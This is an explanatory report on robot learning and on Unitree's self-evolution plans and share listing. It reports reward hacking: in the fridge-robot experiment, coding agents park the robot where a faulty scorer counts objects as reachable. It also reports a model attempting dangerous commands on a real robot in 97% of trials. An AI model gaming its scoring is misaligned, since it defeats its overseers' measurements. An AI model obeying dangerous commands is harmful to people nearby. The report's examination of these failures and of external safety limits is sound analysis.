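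The square arises because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps to get wrong afterwards. If a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it gets an average of about 1.3 steps wrong in a 50-step task and 4.9 in a 100-step task, nearly four times as many. If each mistake had no effect on later steps, the averages would be only 0.05 and 0.1.

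Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, collects demonstrations in the places where the policy goes wrong. For example, the robot reaches for the medicine box by itself and drifts too far left. A person supplies the right movement from that position, and engineers add it to the training data and retrain the policy. After enough rounds, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the person could have recovered from each mistake within a few steps. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes that can't be undone, such as knocking a bottle onto a stone floor.

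Corrections also help real robots. *PRISM* (2026) reports that they raised average success from 38% to 65% on three jobs involving connectors and screws. A new training method that distinguishes large movements from fine adjustments reached 87%.

### Are language models really different?

Wang contrasted robots with language models, whose input and output he called lossless. He is right about the encoding of text, but a language model's mistakes also build up.

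*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment that gave language models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. Their accuracy at each step still fell as the task went on. They also made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models were affected too, though models that reasoned before answering were less affected.

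Wang's contrast also leaves out the robot's ability to look again and correct its course, which a program that replays a fixed movement lacks. The Robot Report describes the human body as a machine that can do very precise work with inexact muscles because its senses constantly guide them. With this kind of correction, inexact inputs and outputs needn't ruin a robot's grasp.

Correction helps more when the robot detects more of its failures. In the 50-step job with 99% success per step, a robot that detects every failure and can retry each failed step once would finish 99.5% of the time. If it detects only half its failures, it would finish about 78% of the time.

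A language model can choose exactly the word a person would have chosen, but a robot's copy of a person's movement is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's errors in continuous movements can grow exponentially with the task's length, even in a system where disturbances normally die away. With separate choices such as words, the errors grow at most as a fixed power of the length, as in Ross and Bagnell's T². For illustration, a 1 mm error that grew by 10% at every step would reach almost 12 cm after 50 steps.

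That is a worst case, and it applies to fairly simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that common techniques, including executing movements in chunks, greatly reduced the growth. They also proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent it.

The more important difference in practice may be that a robot can't always detect the mistakes it needs to correct. A language model has its whole text available, including any mistakes, but a robot's cameras may not show whether the box is stuck, slipping or bending under its fingers.

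### Does a robot need touch?

Brooks thinks most humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data. He wrote in September 2025 that Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots largely on videos of people using their hands. Such videos show how the fingers move but not how hard they press.

He points to an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

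Brooks also disputes the expectation that enough data will solve the problem, as it did for speech, images and text. He argues that engineers in those fields already had good ways to record the signal and keep the parts that matter, partly because they had spent decades sending speech and pictures over long distances. Nobody has a comparable tradition of recording and replaying touch. He concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away, later than Wang's longest estimate.

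The match experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and surer, but the woman still lit the match without feeling in her fingertips. She could sense forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in people doubting humanoids.

Yang, Tangri and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute have since tested touch directly. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), they put cheap pressure pads on a robot's two fingers and ran 1,000 trials. They trained policies with and without touch on the same demonstrations. For three tasks, they also compared robots with and without a wrist camera. All the robots kept their other cameras.

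| Task | Neither (%) | Wrist camera only (%) | Touch only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker pen from an opaque bag | 22 | 50 | 82 | 72 |
| Insert a plug | 15 | 33 | 47 | 50 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22 | 47 | 72 | 65 |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera on all three tasks, although for the plug the difference could have been chance. Touch made no difference when the robot only had to put a rigid block in a box. The results support Brooks on jobs where contact matters and suggest that even crude touch is useful, since the two pads together have about as many sensing points as one human fingertip has receptors. With both touch and the wrist camera, the robot still failed to insert the plug half the time. The team used only one type of arm and sensor, and trained each policy only once.

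Brooks's complaint about missing data is also becoming outdated. *TouchScale* (2026) introduces 500 hours of recordings from people wearing touch-sensitive gloves. Using all the data instead of a fifth of it raised a robot's success rate from 30% to 57.5%. For *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), Han, Peng and colleagues collected about 5,000 hours, two thirds from gloves and the rest from robot hands that people steered.

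Han and colleagues trained a model on these recordings to convert signals from different sensors into a common form. Adding the model to four existing policies raised their success rates by 14 to 26 percentage points across 26 real two-armed tasks. Raw touch signals gave the same policies at most about half that gain. This partly confirms Brooks's argument that the signal needs the right processing, but developers produced useful processing much sooner than his essay might suggest.

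Touch data used in training may also help robots that have no touch sensors. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trained one policy with both sight and touch, then trained a second to imitate it using cameras alone. On four real tasks, the second policy succeeded 72.5% of the time, against 50% for a camera-only policy that had learned without touch. Manufacturers might therefore need touch sensors on the machines that collect data but not on every robot they sell, which would save money and repairs.

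Not every useful system needs thousands of hours of touch data. *SimpleTouch* (2026) describes a policy that learned to use touch while training on each task. The policy succeeded in 71.3% of attempts at four real tasks, compared with 62.5% for a rival policy, FTP-1. FTP-1 had trained on about 3,000 hours of touch data, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). But SimpleTouch still relied on a component already trained on touch data by other researchers, so its results don't show that such data is unnecessary.

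### Practising the last few millimetres

Reinforcement learning can also correct the final error. Xu and colleagues used an ordinary VLA for the easy parts of a job, such as picking up a cable. For the hardest few seconds, they added a much smaller network that learned by trial and error to adjust the VLA's movements, while a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to five hours of robot time. Success at driving in a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot did the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast. It made these gains without touch sensors, which counts against the strongest reading of Brooks's argument.

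Before the practice, the robot would bring a network cable to the socket, back away, adjust and try again. Afterwards it usually pushed the plug straight in. If the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it until it went in, which no demonstration had shown. The robot had learned to let the socket guide the plug, so it no longer had to line the two up perfectly beforehand.

Su, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Precision*, achieved higher success rates on nine laboratory tasks with robots that also measured the force on the arm. π0.5 trained only on demonstrations succeeded 67.8% of the time on average. Their version of π0.5 succeeded in 177 of 180 trials (98.3%) after practising each task for an average of 46 minutes. The table shows five of the tasks, with 20 trials for each success rate.

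| Task | Tolerance either side | Demonstrations only (%) | With practice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a rack of tubes | 0.25 mm | 85 | 100 |
| Attach a pipette tip | 0.25 mm | 50 | 100 |
| Move small glass containers | 0.3 mm | 40 | 90 |
| Brush the inside of a test tube | 3.25 mm | 10 | 95 |
| Transfer liquid with a dropper | 6 mm | 90 | 100 |

Tolerance alone is a poor guide to which jobs were hard. Without practice, the robot usually managed to load the rack, which had a quarter of a millimetre of clearance, but nearly always failed to brush a tube with 13 times as much. It did worst on two jobs with transparent objects, which cameras have trouble locating, and the brushing also required two arms to work together. These results support Wang's emphasis on poor inputs, but also suggest that "the last few millimetres" oversimplifies the problem.

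Gao Jiyang of Galaxea made a bolder claim at the conference, according to Wu and colleagues. He said that when dozens of robots practise together, reinforcement learning can improve their precision from centimetres to millimetres and raise their success rate to 99.9%. Millimetre precision is plausible, since Su and colleagues' robots worked within fractions of a millimetre after less than an hour's practice. A 99.9% success rate would matter a great deal for long jobs, but 177 successes in 180 trials is about 98.3%, which is well short of it. To show a rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, a robot would need about 3,000 successes in a row. A fleet could make that many attempts fairly quickly, but the report of his speech gives no test results.

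The robot also has to practise each job separately. At 46 minutes each, practising 50 household chores would take about 38 hours, with somebody nearby to step in when the robot went wrong. Su and colleagues recorded 60 to 120 demonstrations of each task before practice began.

A skill that transfers between jobs would avoid much of that work. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes a policy trained only in simulation, on a single task with a six-sided peg. With force feedback, it succeeded in 95% of attempts at eight real insertion tasks it had not been trained on. The tightest hole in the project's tests left a gap of 0.02 mm. This shows that precision and generalization can go together, at least within one family of tasks, but putting a peg in a hole is still a much narrower skill than handling whatever is on a bedside table.

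### A better hand

Engineers can also make the robot's errors matter less. If the hand's error has a standard deviation of 5 mm, a gripper that tolerates 10 mm either side instead of 5 mm raises success from 68% to 95%. Halving the error would have the same effect. Soft fingers increase this tolerance because they bend around an object that isn't quite where the robot expected it.

Most robots still use two flat fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Jointed hands do have one advantage for training because they resemble the hands of the people who provide the data. *Spark-0* (2026) builds on this resemblance with touch-sensitive gloves that fit both human and robot hands, so the same sensors can record both. It used the gloves to record 1,000 hours of people handling objects.

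Sometimes changing the object is easier than changing the robot. Many warehouse robots pick things up with suction cups, and Brooks notes that the materials for soft parcels have developed alongside the cups to make the parcels easier to grab. A drug company could also make its medicine boxes easier for robots to pick up, but a household robot would still have to handle everything else in the house.

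## Can AI that writes robot code speed up progress?

The robots that learned to drive screws and brush test tubes practised for minutes or hours, but engineers first had to write the training programs and work out why methods failed. They would have to repeat much of this work for the next job. Wang's self-evolution loop would give most of it to a coding agent, an AI model that can write, run and correct programs with little help.

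### One turn of the loop

Unitree's founder first presented the idea at a lunch after the share listing on 19 August, the day before his speech. Suppose engineers used the loop to teach a robot to put a medicine box on a high shelf. They might limit how fast the arm can move and give the agent a simulator and a program that finds objects in pictures. The agent would search for papers and open-source code on grasping, then write either a program that moves the arm directly or one that trains a policy to move it. Testing in simulation would catch the obvious mistakes before a real robot tried the best version. The AI and human judges might then take off points because the box ended up on its side, and the agent would change the code and start again.

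In September, Unitree's founder added that the loop would keep the versions that did well and that he wanted thousands of humanoids to train in batches.

The term "self-evolution" slightly overstates what happens here. The robot's software changes, but the AI model that writes it stays the same until its developer releases a new one, and people still choose the goals.

Wang gave three reasons for the loop: Unitree would benefit from every improvement in the underlying AI models, it could combine many kinds of data, and skills would accumulate.

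### Where the idea comes from

Language models have written robot code for several years. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Code as Policies, a 2023 system in which a language model wrote programs by combining functions that people still had to write. For the medicine box, such a program might call one function to find the box, another to move the hand above it and a third to close the gripper.

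Eureka, published in 2024, used a language model to write the reward function, the scoring rule for reinforcement learning. For the medicine box, the first version might give the robot points for bringing its hand closer. If the training results showed the hand hovering beside the box without touching it, the model would revise the function to add points for lifting. Engineers otherwise do this work for every new task. DrEureka, from the same year, also used the model to set how widely the simulated conditions varied, so that the policy would work on a real robot.

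Both systems made their revisions in simulation, where Eureka could run thousands of attempts a minute. DrEureka put a policy on a real robot only after the revisions had stopped. Wang's loop would instead use results from real robots to decide what to change next.

### Eight robots and eight coding agents

Xiao and colleagues at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had already built such a loop by June 2026. The team included Ken Goldberg, who warned of the 100,000-year data gap. They set up eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent.

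The agents first wrote programs to reset the scene after each attempt and check whether the attempt had succeeded, while people reviewed their work. A few minutes of recorded successes and failures were enough to develop a success checker. For a job that involved pushing pins into holes 4 mm across, the checker combined the camera's view of the pin, the height of the hand and the force on the arm.

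After that, the agents worked on their own. They read papers, edited the training code, ran attempts on the robots and copied one another's successful ideas. They reached a 99% success rate on tasks that included inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. Keeping the policy close to human demonstrations during reinforcement learning raised the success rate for inserting pins by 10.8 percentage points. Later ideas added about one point each.

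The 99% success rate is less impressive than it sounds because the robot could retry up to eight times. If every try were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% in eight tries. The policies were probably much better than that, because real retries aren't independent and the pin task also required 50 successes in a row. Retrying is harmless with a pin, but in other tasks a failed try can do damage, such as spilling a full glass of water.

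The experiment also suggests that Wang's loop could help with the last few millimetres, because an agent that can set up real-world practice can make a robot precise at one job without an engineer choosing the method.

Simulation was a poor guide to which agents would succeed. All three coding agents the team compared could push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two failed on a real robot. Those two could evidently write working code, but friction and the block's movement varied between attempts.

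Some evidence supported the claim that skills accumulate. After the pin job, the agents summarized what they had learned, and new agents used the summary to reach a high success rate at inserting graphics cards into a computer's motherboard. But the two jobs are quite similar.

### 123 rounds and no mustard on the shelf

A longer experiment went much worse. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang Jiaming, 2026) describes a run at the National University of Singapore in which coding agents rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The robot never completed its task of putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps.

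The agents did some good work early on. No instruction mentioned that the condiments started outside the cameras' view. Once the scoring system reported this correctly, the agents requested a model for choosing where to look, found a bug in it and turned the model into a search skill.

The agents couldn't get the robot to identify the top shelf reliably. Its vision software could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was on top. The agents could only write code, so they wrote rules about edges and gaps, which grew to about three thousand lines and still often picked the shelf below. A fairly small vision-language model, which can interpret a whole picture, located the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang Jiaming tried, in about a second each. The agents installed models of this kind only after a person suggested it, and the robot's code never called them.

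Errors in the scoring system misled the agents even more. For much of the run, the system counted an object as reachable if it was within a certain distance of the arm's base. The agents learned to park the robot at almost exactly that distance, hundreds of times to within a millimetre, where the arm couldn't reach the object. In an easier task, most of the few successes were accidents in which the robot dropped something and it fell into the sink.

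People had stopped writing robot code and instead spent their time fixing the scoring and testing system. They made 113 repairs, about two for every agent-written change that passed the tests.

Improvements to later steps also had little effect. Suppose the robot finds the shelf in 10% of its attempts, grasps the jar in 50% of those, and completes the task after 20% of those grasps. It finishes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1% of its attempts. If an agent raises the grasping rate to 90%, the robot still finishes just 1.8%. Only one attempt in ten reaches the grasp, so the agent also has little evidence for improving it.

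These results count against two of Wang Xingxing's reasons. New skills accumulated in the robot's software, but the robot got no better at the job. The newer GPT-6 Astra also replaced GPT-5.6 Sol after round 75, and the robot still never succeeded at the job. That is weak evidence about the models, since the newer one ran with less reasoning effort and the faulty scoring would have misled any model.

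Unitree's human judges might catch some of these errors. A person would notice at once that a jar had landed in the sink by accident, but would find it much harder to see that a failed grasp began two steps earlier, when the robot parked in the wrong place. The agent needs that information to fix the error.

This was one run on one main task, without a comparison group. The Nvidia experiment used short jobs and carefully checked scoring, while the fridge robot had a long job and faulty scoring, so it isn't clear which difference mattered more. A household robot would have long jobs, and its developers would need good scoring for each one.

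### When the AI model controls the robot itself

A general-purpose model can also control a robot while it moves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared this with code-writing in tests for the AI company Anthropic. The tests used simulated versions of two Unitree robots, the G1 humanoid and the Go2 dog.

Direct control was far too slow to keep the legged robots balanced, which would take about 83 commands a second. The models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulator between commands to allow for this delay, but no model got the G1 to stand up from the floor with this method or any other they tried.

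Code avoids the delay, because a model can take minutes to write a program that then reacts in milliseconds. Several models wrote short programs that kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes the same approach on physical robots, with agents writing and refining programs that handle the fast movements by themselves.

Berman and colleagues also gave each model four hours and a graphics processor to train walking robots by reinforcement learning, and let it change the reward function. This task is close to the small example in Wang's speech. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies. But on three simpler tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a control program directly. Wang's remark that agents write simple reinforcement-learning programs "fairly well"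 seems about right for mid-2026.

Newer models have improved quickly at direct control. 虎嗅网's *王兴兴提前具身智能临界点判断，梁文锋与DeepSeek加速靠近机器人* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 0.88% across all 42 RoboDojo tasks, while GPT-6 Astra had 22.48%. This is the best evidence for Wang's first reason, since the gain came from a general-purpose model without any work by robot companies.

The score rises much further if the model gets more help. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers let GPT-6 Astra study the training demonstrations beforehand, write its own notes and helper programs, and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Success on RoboDojo reached 81.9%, mostly because the model could detect a failed movement and try something else. But an average attempt took more than three hours.

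GPT-6 Astra also worked well as a supervisor. π0.5, trained for RoboDojo, succeeded in 6.9% of attempts by itself, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 15.6% without extra help. When π0.5 proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra corrected them four at a time, success rose to 25.8%. Adding the notes from demonstrations roughly doubled that to 54.2%, but required about seven times as much model input and output. In Berman and colleagues' tests a few months earlier, a VLA had done worse with a supervising model than alone.

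The same team then put GPT-6 Astra in control of eight real robots, including a Unitree G1. The model worked without demonstrations and usually had an hour for each attempt. The table shows some of the results.

| Job | Robot | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place rigid objects | Several | 17 of 18 |
| Fold cloth | One arm | 2 of 4 |
| Insert a plug | Three different robots | 0 of 11 |
| Find its way and search | Arm on a wheeled base | 9 of 23 |
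| Pick up an object and drop it | Unitree G1 | 2 of 3 |
| Turn, walk to a place and stop | Unitree G1 | 3 of 3 |

Seventeen out of 18 is remarkable for a model with no training on those robots. On one two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm to point its wrist camera into a vase, then put a flower in. People who steer robots rarely do this because they can see the vase themselves, so a policy that copied them would be unlikely to learn it.

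The plug results show how much is still missing when a robot has to bring parts into contact. Xiao and colleagues' robots inserted pins almost perfectly after practice, while GPT-6 Astra never inserted a plug. The robots and parts differed, but the results suggest that a model's code can be more useful than its hand-eye coordination, at least for now.

### What has Unitree shown?

Unitree has shown much less than these research groups. In August it presented the diagram of the loop and a small example. In October, Wang said his team had been testing GPT-6 on robots. China Daily quotes him as saying "the results are actually very good". *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？* (Hu Shujuan, 2026) reports milder wording, closer to "not bad". Neither account names the tasks or gives a success rate.

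Later that month, he told a conference for Unitree's partners that since GPT-6, AI had shown the first signs of solving the problems of the physical world, according to 界面's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026). He also revised his forecast.

These remarks are compatible with the outside tests. A model that picks up rigid objects 17 times out of 18 would impress someone who had spent ten years programming robots, who might pay less attention to its results with plugs. But three trials on a G1, two of them successful, are too few to estimate a success rate, and Wang's statements are not measurements.

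Putting GPT-6 on a robot tests whether the model can do a job. It doesn't test the loop, in which the model would make the next version of the robot better. Hu Shujuan reports that Wang called self-evolution in robotics still rather primitive, with human engineers doing the training and debugging, while he thought the leading language-model companies might nearly achieve it for their own models in 2026 or 2027.

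Unitree could settle much of this by giving a team of engineers and a coding agent the same ten new jobs and the same robots, then reporting how long each took to reach a 95% success rate. Outsiders are starting to do parts of this comparison. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), an AI testing company, introduced a test in which language models control a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks.

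### Which steps would get faster?

A coding agent can search papers and rewrite a program in minutes instead of days. How much that speeds up development depends on how long the other steps take, and testing a change on real robots can take longer than writing it.

Suppose an agent has written a new version of a policy and wants to know if it is better than the old one. Telling an 80% success rate from a 70% rate takes about 294 attempts with each version. Telling 99% from 98% takes about 2,300 with each. If an attempt lasts two minutes, including putting everything back, the comparison takes this long:

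| Improvement to confirm | One robot | Eight robots | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 80% | 20 hours | 2.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| 98% to 99% | 155 hours | 19 hours | 10 minutes |

Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to write the new version and an agent needs six minutes. With one robot, the agent shortens the first comparison from about 28 hours to 20, making the work 1.4 times as fast. With eight robots, the work is about four times as fast. Fast coding therefore helps a company with many robots much more, which helps explain why Wang wants to train thousands at once. A thousand basic G1s would cost 85 million yuan at list price, about 2% of what Unitree planned to invest from the share sale, though hands, space and repairs would add to that.

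In practice, adding robots helps less than this arithmetic suggests. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight, the time to learn the block-pushing job fell from about 5 hours to 2, while total robot time rose from 5 hours to 16. The robots often stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or studied one another's work, and the cost of running the agents grew faster than the number of robots. The AI was sometimes the bottleneck, so faster models would have helped.

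Simulation can reduce the number of attempts needed on a real robot. *SimEX* (2026) describes a system that uses each real attempt to test many possible repairs in a simulator, then tries only the promising ones on the robot. This should work well if the arm hit the shelf, because a simulator can reproduce the shelf's position, but less well if the box slipped between the fingers, because simulators are least accurate at modeling contact.

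Someone or something also has to prepare each attempt. A robot can pull a pin out of a hole and start again. But someone has to mess up a bedroom before a robot can practise tidying it again, and a robot that cuts zip ties needs a new one every time. Each attempt must also be scored correctly. Xiao and colleagues managed this for a few narrow jobs with a one-time effort on each. Fifty household chores would need fifty such efforts unless the agents can learn to build the scoring systems without help.

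Faster coding helps generalization least. A loop that runs in one laboratory may only produce policies for that laboratory more quickly. The fridge experiment had this problem even in simulation. It reused the same four starting scenes for each task, and a fix for the top shelf that had passed every test later stopped working when the robot's viewpoint changed. To improve generalization, Unitree would have to run the loop in many different places, which the agents cannot create by writing code.

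For these reasons, the loop seems more likely to help in factories first. A factory needs a robot to learn one new job in a known place, with a result that a camera can check. That is close to what the Nvidia experiment achieved. Wang's 80% test requires a robot to do jobs that nobody has set up for it, in homes where no agent has practised.

### Limits on what the code may do

A small mistake in robot code can drive an arm into a table, while in other software it usually just crashes the program. Xiao and colleagues let their agents run commands without asking permission, so they put the safety limits outside the agents' control. If an arm left a permitted area or moved in a forbidden way, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. The grippers had a force limit, so a bad contact made the hand stall instead of breaking something.

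The team that tested GPT-6 Astra on eight robots kept a person at an emergency stop throughout, a sensible precaution because models can't be relied on to refuse plainly dangerous instructions. According to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to carry out such instructions in 97% of trials on a real two-armed robot.

These methods are harder to use on a humanoid. An arm fixed to a table can stop at any moment, but a walking robot that suddenly stops may fall on someone nearby. A humanoid also needs a lot of force to stay upright, so engineers can't limit the force in its legs as tightly as in a gripper. The danger grows with weight, and in 网易智能's transcript Wang says the GD01, the walking machine that carries a person, weighs about 500 kg with its rider.

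## Why did Unitree's shares rise 460% on their first day?

The day before Wang presented the self-evolution loop in Beijing, investors in Shanghai valued Unitree at about 342 billion yuan, roughly 200 times its 2025 revenue. Yet its humanoids had hardly begun to do useful work. High hopes for robots partly explain the valuation, but the way China sells new shares probably mattered about as much.

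### The offering and the first day

Unitree opened subscriptions on 10 August. It offered about 40.45 million new shares, equal to a tenth of the company after the sale, at 150.80 yuan each, China Daily reported. That price valued Unitree at 61 billion yuan ($9 billion). The sale raised 6.1 billion yuan, above the company's target of 4.2 billion, according to Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026).

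Unitree's shares began trading on 19 August at 1,100 yuan, 629% above the offer price. They closed at 845 yuan, up 460.34% from the offer price, according to 香港商報's *宇樹科技首日報收於845元 漲460.34%* (2026).

Unitree's shares made their whole gain before ordinary trading started, then fell, which makes it slightly misleading to say that they rose 460% on their first day. The Shanghai exchange collects orders before the opening and sets the single price at which the most shares can trade, so nobody could buy on the exchange at close to 150.80 yuan. Anyone who bought at the opening had lost 23% by the close.

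Investors traded 23.16 billion yuan of shares that day, and 85.28% of the tradable shares changed hands, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026). The average price works out at about 900 yuan a share, so the average buyer was also losing money by the close.

A widely quoted valuation of $66 billion comes from the opening price. At 1,100 yuan a share, Unitree was worth 444.9 billion yuan, or $66 billion at August's exchange rate. Gordon gave that as its value after the first day's surge, but at the closing price it was worth 341.8 billion yuan, or about $51 billion.

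### Why was the offer price so low?

When a company joins the STAR Market, the banks running the share sale ask funds and other institutions how many shares they want and at what price. The banks throw out the highest bids and normally set one price near the middle of the rest. The remaining institutions that bid at least that price split the stock and pay that price for it.

A fund risks exclusion if it bids too high and gets nothing if it bids too low. Each fund therefore has an incentive to guess what the others will bid, regardless of what it thinks the company is worth. All the funds also benefit from a low price. Regulators also try to keep valuations down, to protect small investors in case a new share disappoints, Gordon writes.

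Demand for Unitree's shares at 150.80 yuan far exceeded supply. After the exclusions, institutions' applications totaled 71.46 billion shares, about 2,761 times the number initially set aside for them and 177 times as many as Unitree has. Those shares would have cost 10.8 trillion yuan ($1.6 trillion).

No fund expected to pay for its full order. Funds pay only for the shares they receive, so a fund that expects to get a tiny fraction of its order has good reason to ask for far more than it wants. The figure shows that institutions thought the offer price was a bargain, but not how much more they would have paid.

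Large first-day gains are common under this system. Over the previous three years, newly listed Chinese shares rose by an average of 226% on their first day, according to *China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%* (Dina, 2026). A gain of that size would have taken Unitree to about 492 yuan. By this rough measure, half of its 694-yuan jump was normal for a new Chinese share, and the other half needs an explanation specific to Unitree or to the mood that August.

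Shares in CXMT, a Chinese memory chip maker, also rose 460% on their first day in Shanghai, on 27 July. CXMT had raised more than $8 billion, so even a very large offering by a company that doesn't make humanoids could jump that much. Its shares kept climbing, and by the time Unitree listed, CXMT was the most valuable company in China.

### Many buyers and few sellers

Ma reports that only 30.09 million of Unitree's 404.46 million shares, or 7.44%, were available to trade at first (the free float). Chinese rules prevent a controlling shareholder such as Wang from selling for three years after a listing, and most earlier investors from selling for at least one year. Some buyers in the offering also had to agree to hold their shares for a time.

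A small float can raise the price even if nobody changes their mind about the company. Suppose 100 investors each want one share, and the most they would pay ranges from 10 yuan to 1,000 yuan in steps of 10. If 50 shares are for sale, the price has to be just over 500 yuan for exactly 50 investors to buy. If only seven are for sale, the price can be more than 930 yuan, because the sellers need only the seven investors willing to pay the most.

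At the close, the tradable shares were worth about 25 billion yuan. Their price valued the whole company at 342 billion yuan, but most of its owners couldn't sell.

Short sellers can sometimes hold down such a price by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. But this is hard in China. In 2024 the securities regulator banned the lending of locked-up shares, then suspended a scheme through which brokers had obtained many of the shares they lent. A fund manager who owned no Unitree shares and thought 1,100 yuan was absurd could do little except not buy.

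The STAR Market's price rules also let the rise happen in one day, though they explain its speed better than its size. Shares there can normally rise or fall by no more than 20% a day, but this limit doesn't apply for the first five trading days. With the limit, Unitree would have needed ten trading days to reach 845 yuan. The exchange pauses trading for ten minutes if a new share moves 30% from its opening price, and again at 60%, but these pauses can't prevent a very high opening.

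Industry insiders cited in *Unitree's post-IPO stock pullback tests how investors value humanoid robot pioneer commercialization* (Zhang, 2026) said that Unitree's scarcity value as the "first humanoid robot stock" also helped push up the price. Unitree is the first only on the mainland exchanges, because UBTech has traded in Hong Kong since late 2023. The scarcity may not last, since Ma counts at least 46 robotics-related companies waiting to list in Hong Kong.

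None of the reports measures how much each of these conditions added to the rise. The small float and the lack of short sellers probably affect most new Chinese shares to some degree, so the average gain of 226% already reflects them. Unitree's fame, its rarity and the enthusiasm for AI seem more likely to account for the rest of the rise.

### How many times its profit was Unitree worth?

Investors often judge a share by its price-to-earnings ratio, the value of the company divided by its annual profit. At the offer price, Unitree's ratio was 219.23, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges nearly 630% on Shanghai market debut* (2026), citing the prospectus. The industry average was 38.56, so the offer price was low only compared with what buyers were willing to pay.

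Unitree's price-to-earnings ratio of 219 at the offer price uses its 2025 net profit of 278.21 million yuan. Press reports often put the profit at about 600 million yuan, which would make the ratio roughly 100. Both ratios are correct. The prospectus also gives a profit of 590.75 million yuan before "non-recurring" items such as the large charge for staff shares, but companies listing in China normally use the lower of the two profits when they state the ratio for their offer price.

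| Share price | Value of Unitree (billion yuan) | Multiple of 2025 net profit | Multiple of 2025 profit before one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150.80 yuan (offer) | 61 | 219 | 103 |
| 1,100 yuan (opening) | 445 | 1,599 | 753 |
| 845 yuan (first close) | 342 | 1,228 | 579 |

I think the last column is the fairer guide. The staff shares were a cost to the other owners, whose stakes shrank, but Unitree is unlikely to record such a large charge every year. Even so, 579 years of profit at the 2025 level is a very high price for a company.

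Two more price-to-earnings ratios caused confusion in late August. Ma cites about 877, while 金融界's *宇树科技重挫逾10%股价回撤超44%，市值跌破2500亿元* (2026) gives 421 at almost the same share price. The higher ratio fits the net profit for 2025, and the lower one fits the profit of about 584 million yuan for the 12 months to June 2026, which no longer included the charge for staff shares. 金融界 also describes the ratio of 219 as excluding one-off items, but it includes them.

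The brokerage Nomura valued the shares by sales instead of profit. On the day trading began, it advised clients to buy and set a target of 370 yuan, 25 times the sales per share it expected in 2027. The target implies total sales of about 6 billion yuan that year, 3.5 times sales in 2025. At 845 yuan, investors were paying 57 times the expected 2027 sales per share.

Nomura's target was 145% above the offer price but 56% below the first day's close. Nomura presumably based its "buy" recommendation on the offer price, since it makes little sense to recommend a share at more than twice its target. Its forecast was already optimistic. If Unitree's sales in the last quarter of 2026 match those in the third, they will total about 2.5 billion yuan for the year and would have to rise by about 140% in 2027 to meet that forecast.

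### The fall and the recovery

The shares opened 6.51% lower on 20 August, the morning of Wang's speech, according to TechWeb's *宇树科技盘中跌超17% 市值跌破3000亿元* (2026). They closed at 687 yuan, down 18.7%, as reported in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026). By 24 August Unitree was worth less than the American robot maker Figure, which investors had valued at $39 billion in a private funding round a year earlier.

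| Date in 2026 | Share price (yuan) | Value of Unitree (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August, close | 845 | 342 |
| 20 August, close | 687 | 278 |
| 24 August, close | 603 | 244 |
| 15 October, low | 404 | 163 |
| 10 November, high | 809 | 327 |
| 20 November, close | 590 | 239 |
| 30 November, close | 811 | 328 |
| 1 December, close | 746 | 302 |

Some of the August fall had little to do with robots. Shen Meng, of the investment bank Chanson & Co, blamed the fall partly on a wave of large share offerings that left less money for other shares, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap* (2026). Chinese technology shares had also been falling for weeks. 金融界 reported that an index of mainland semiconductor companies was about 30% below its July peak.

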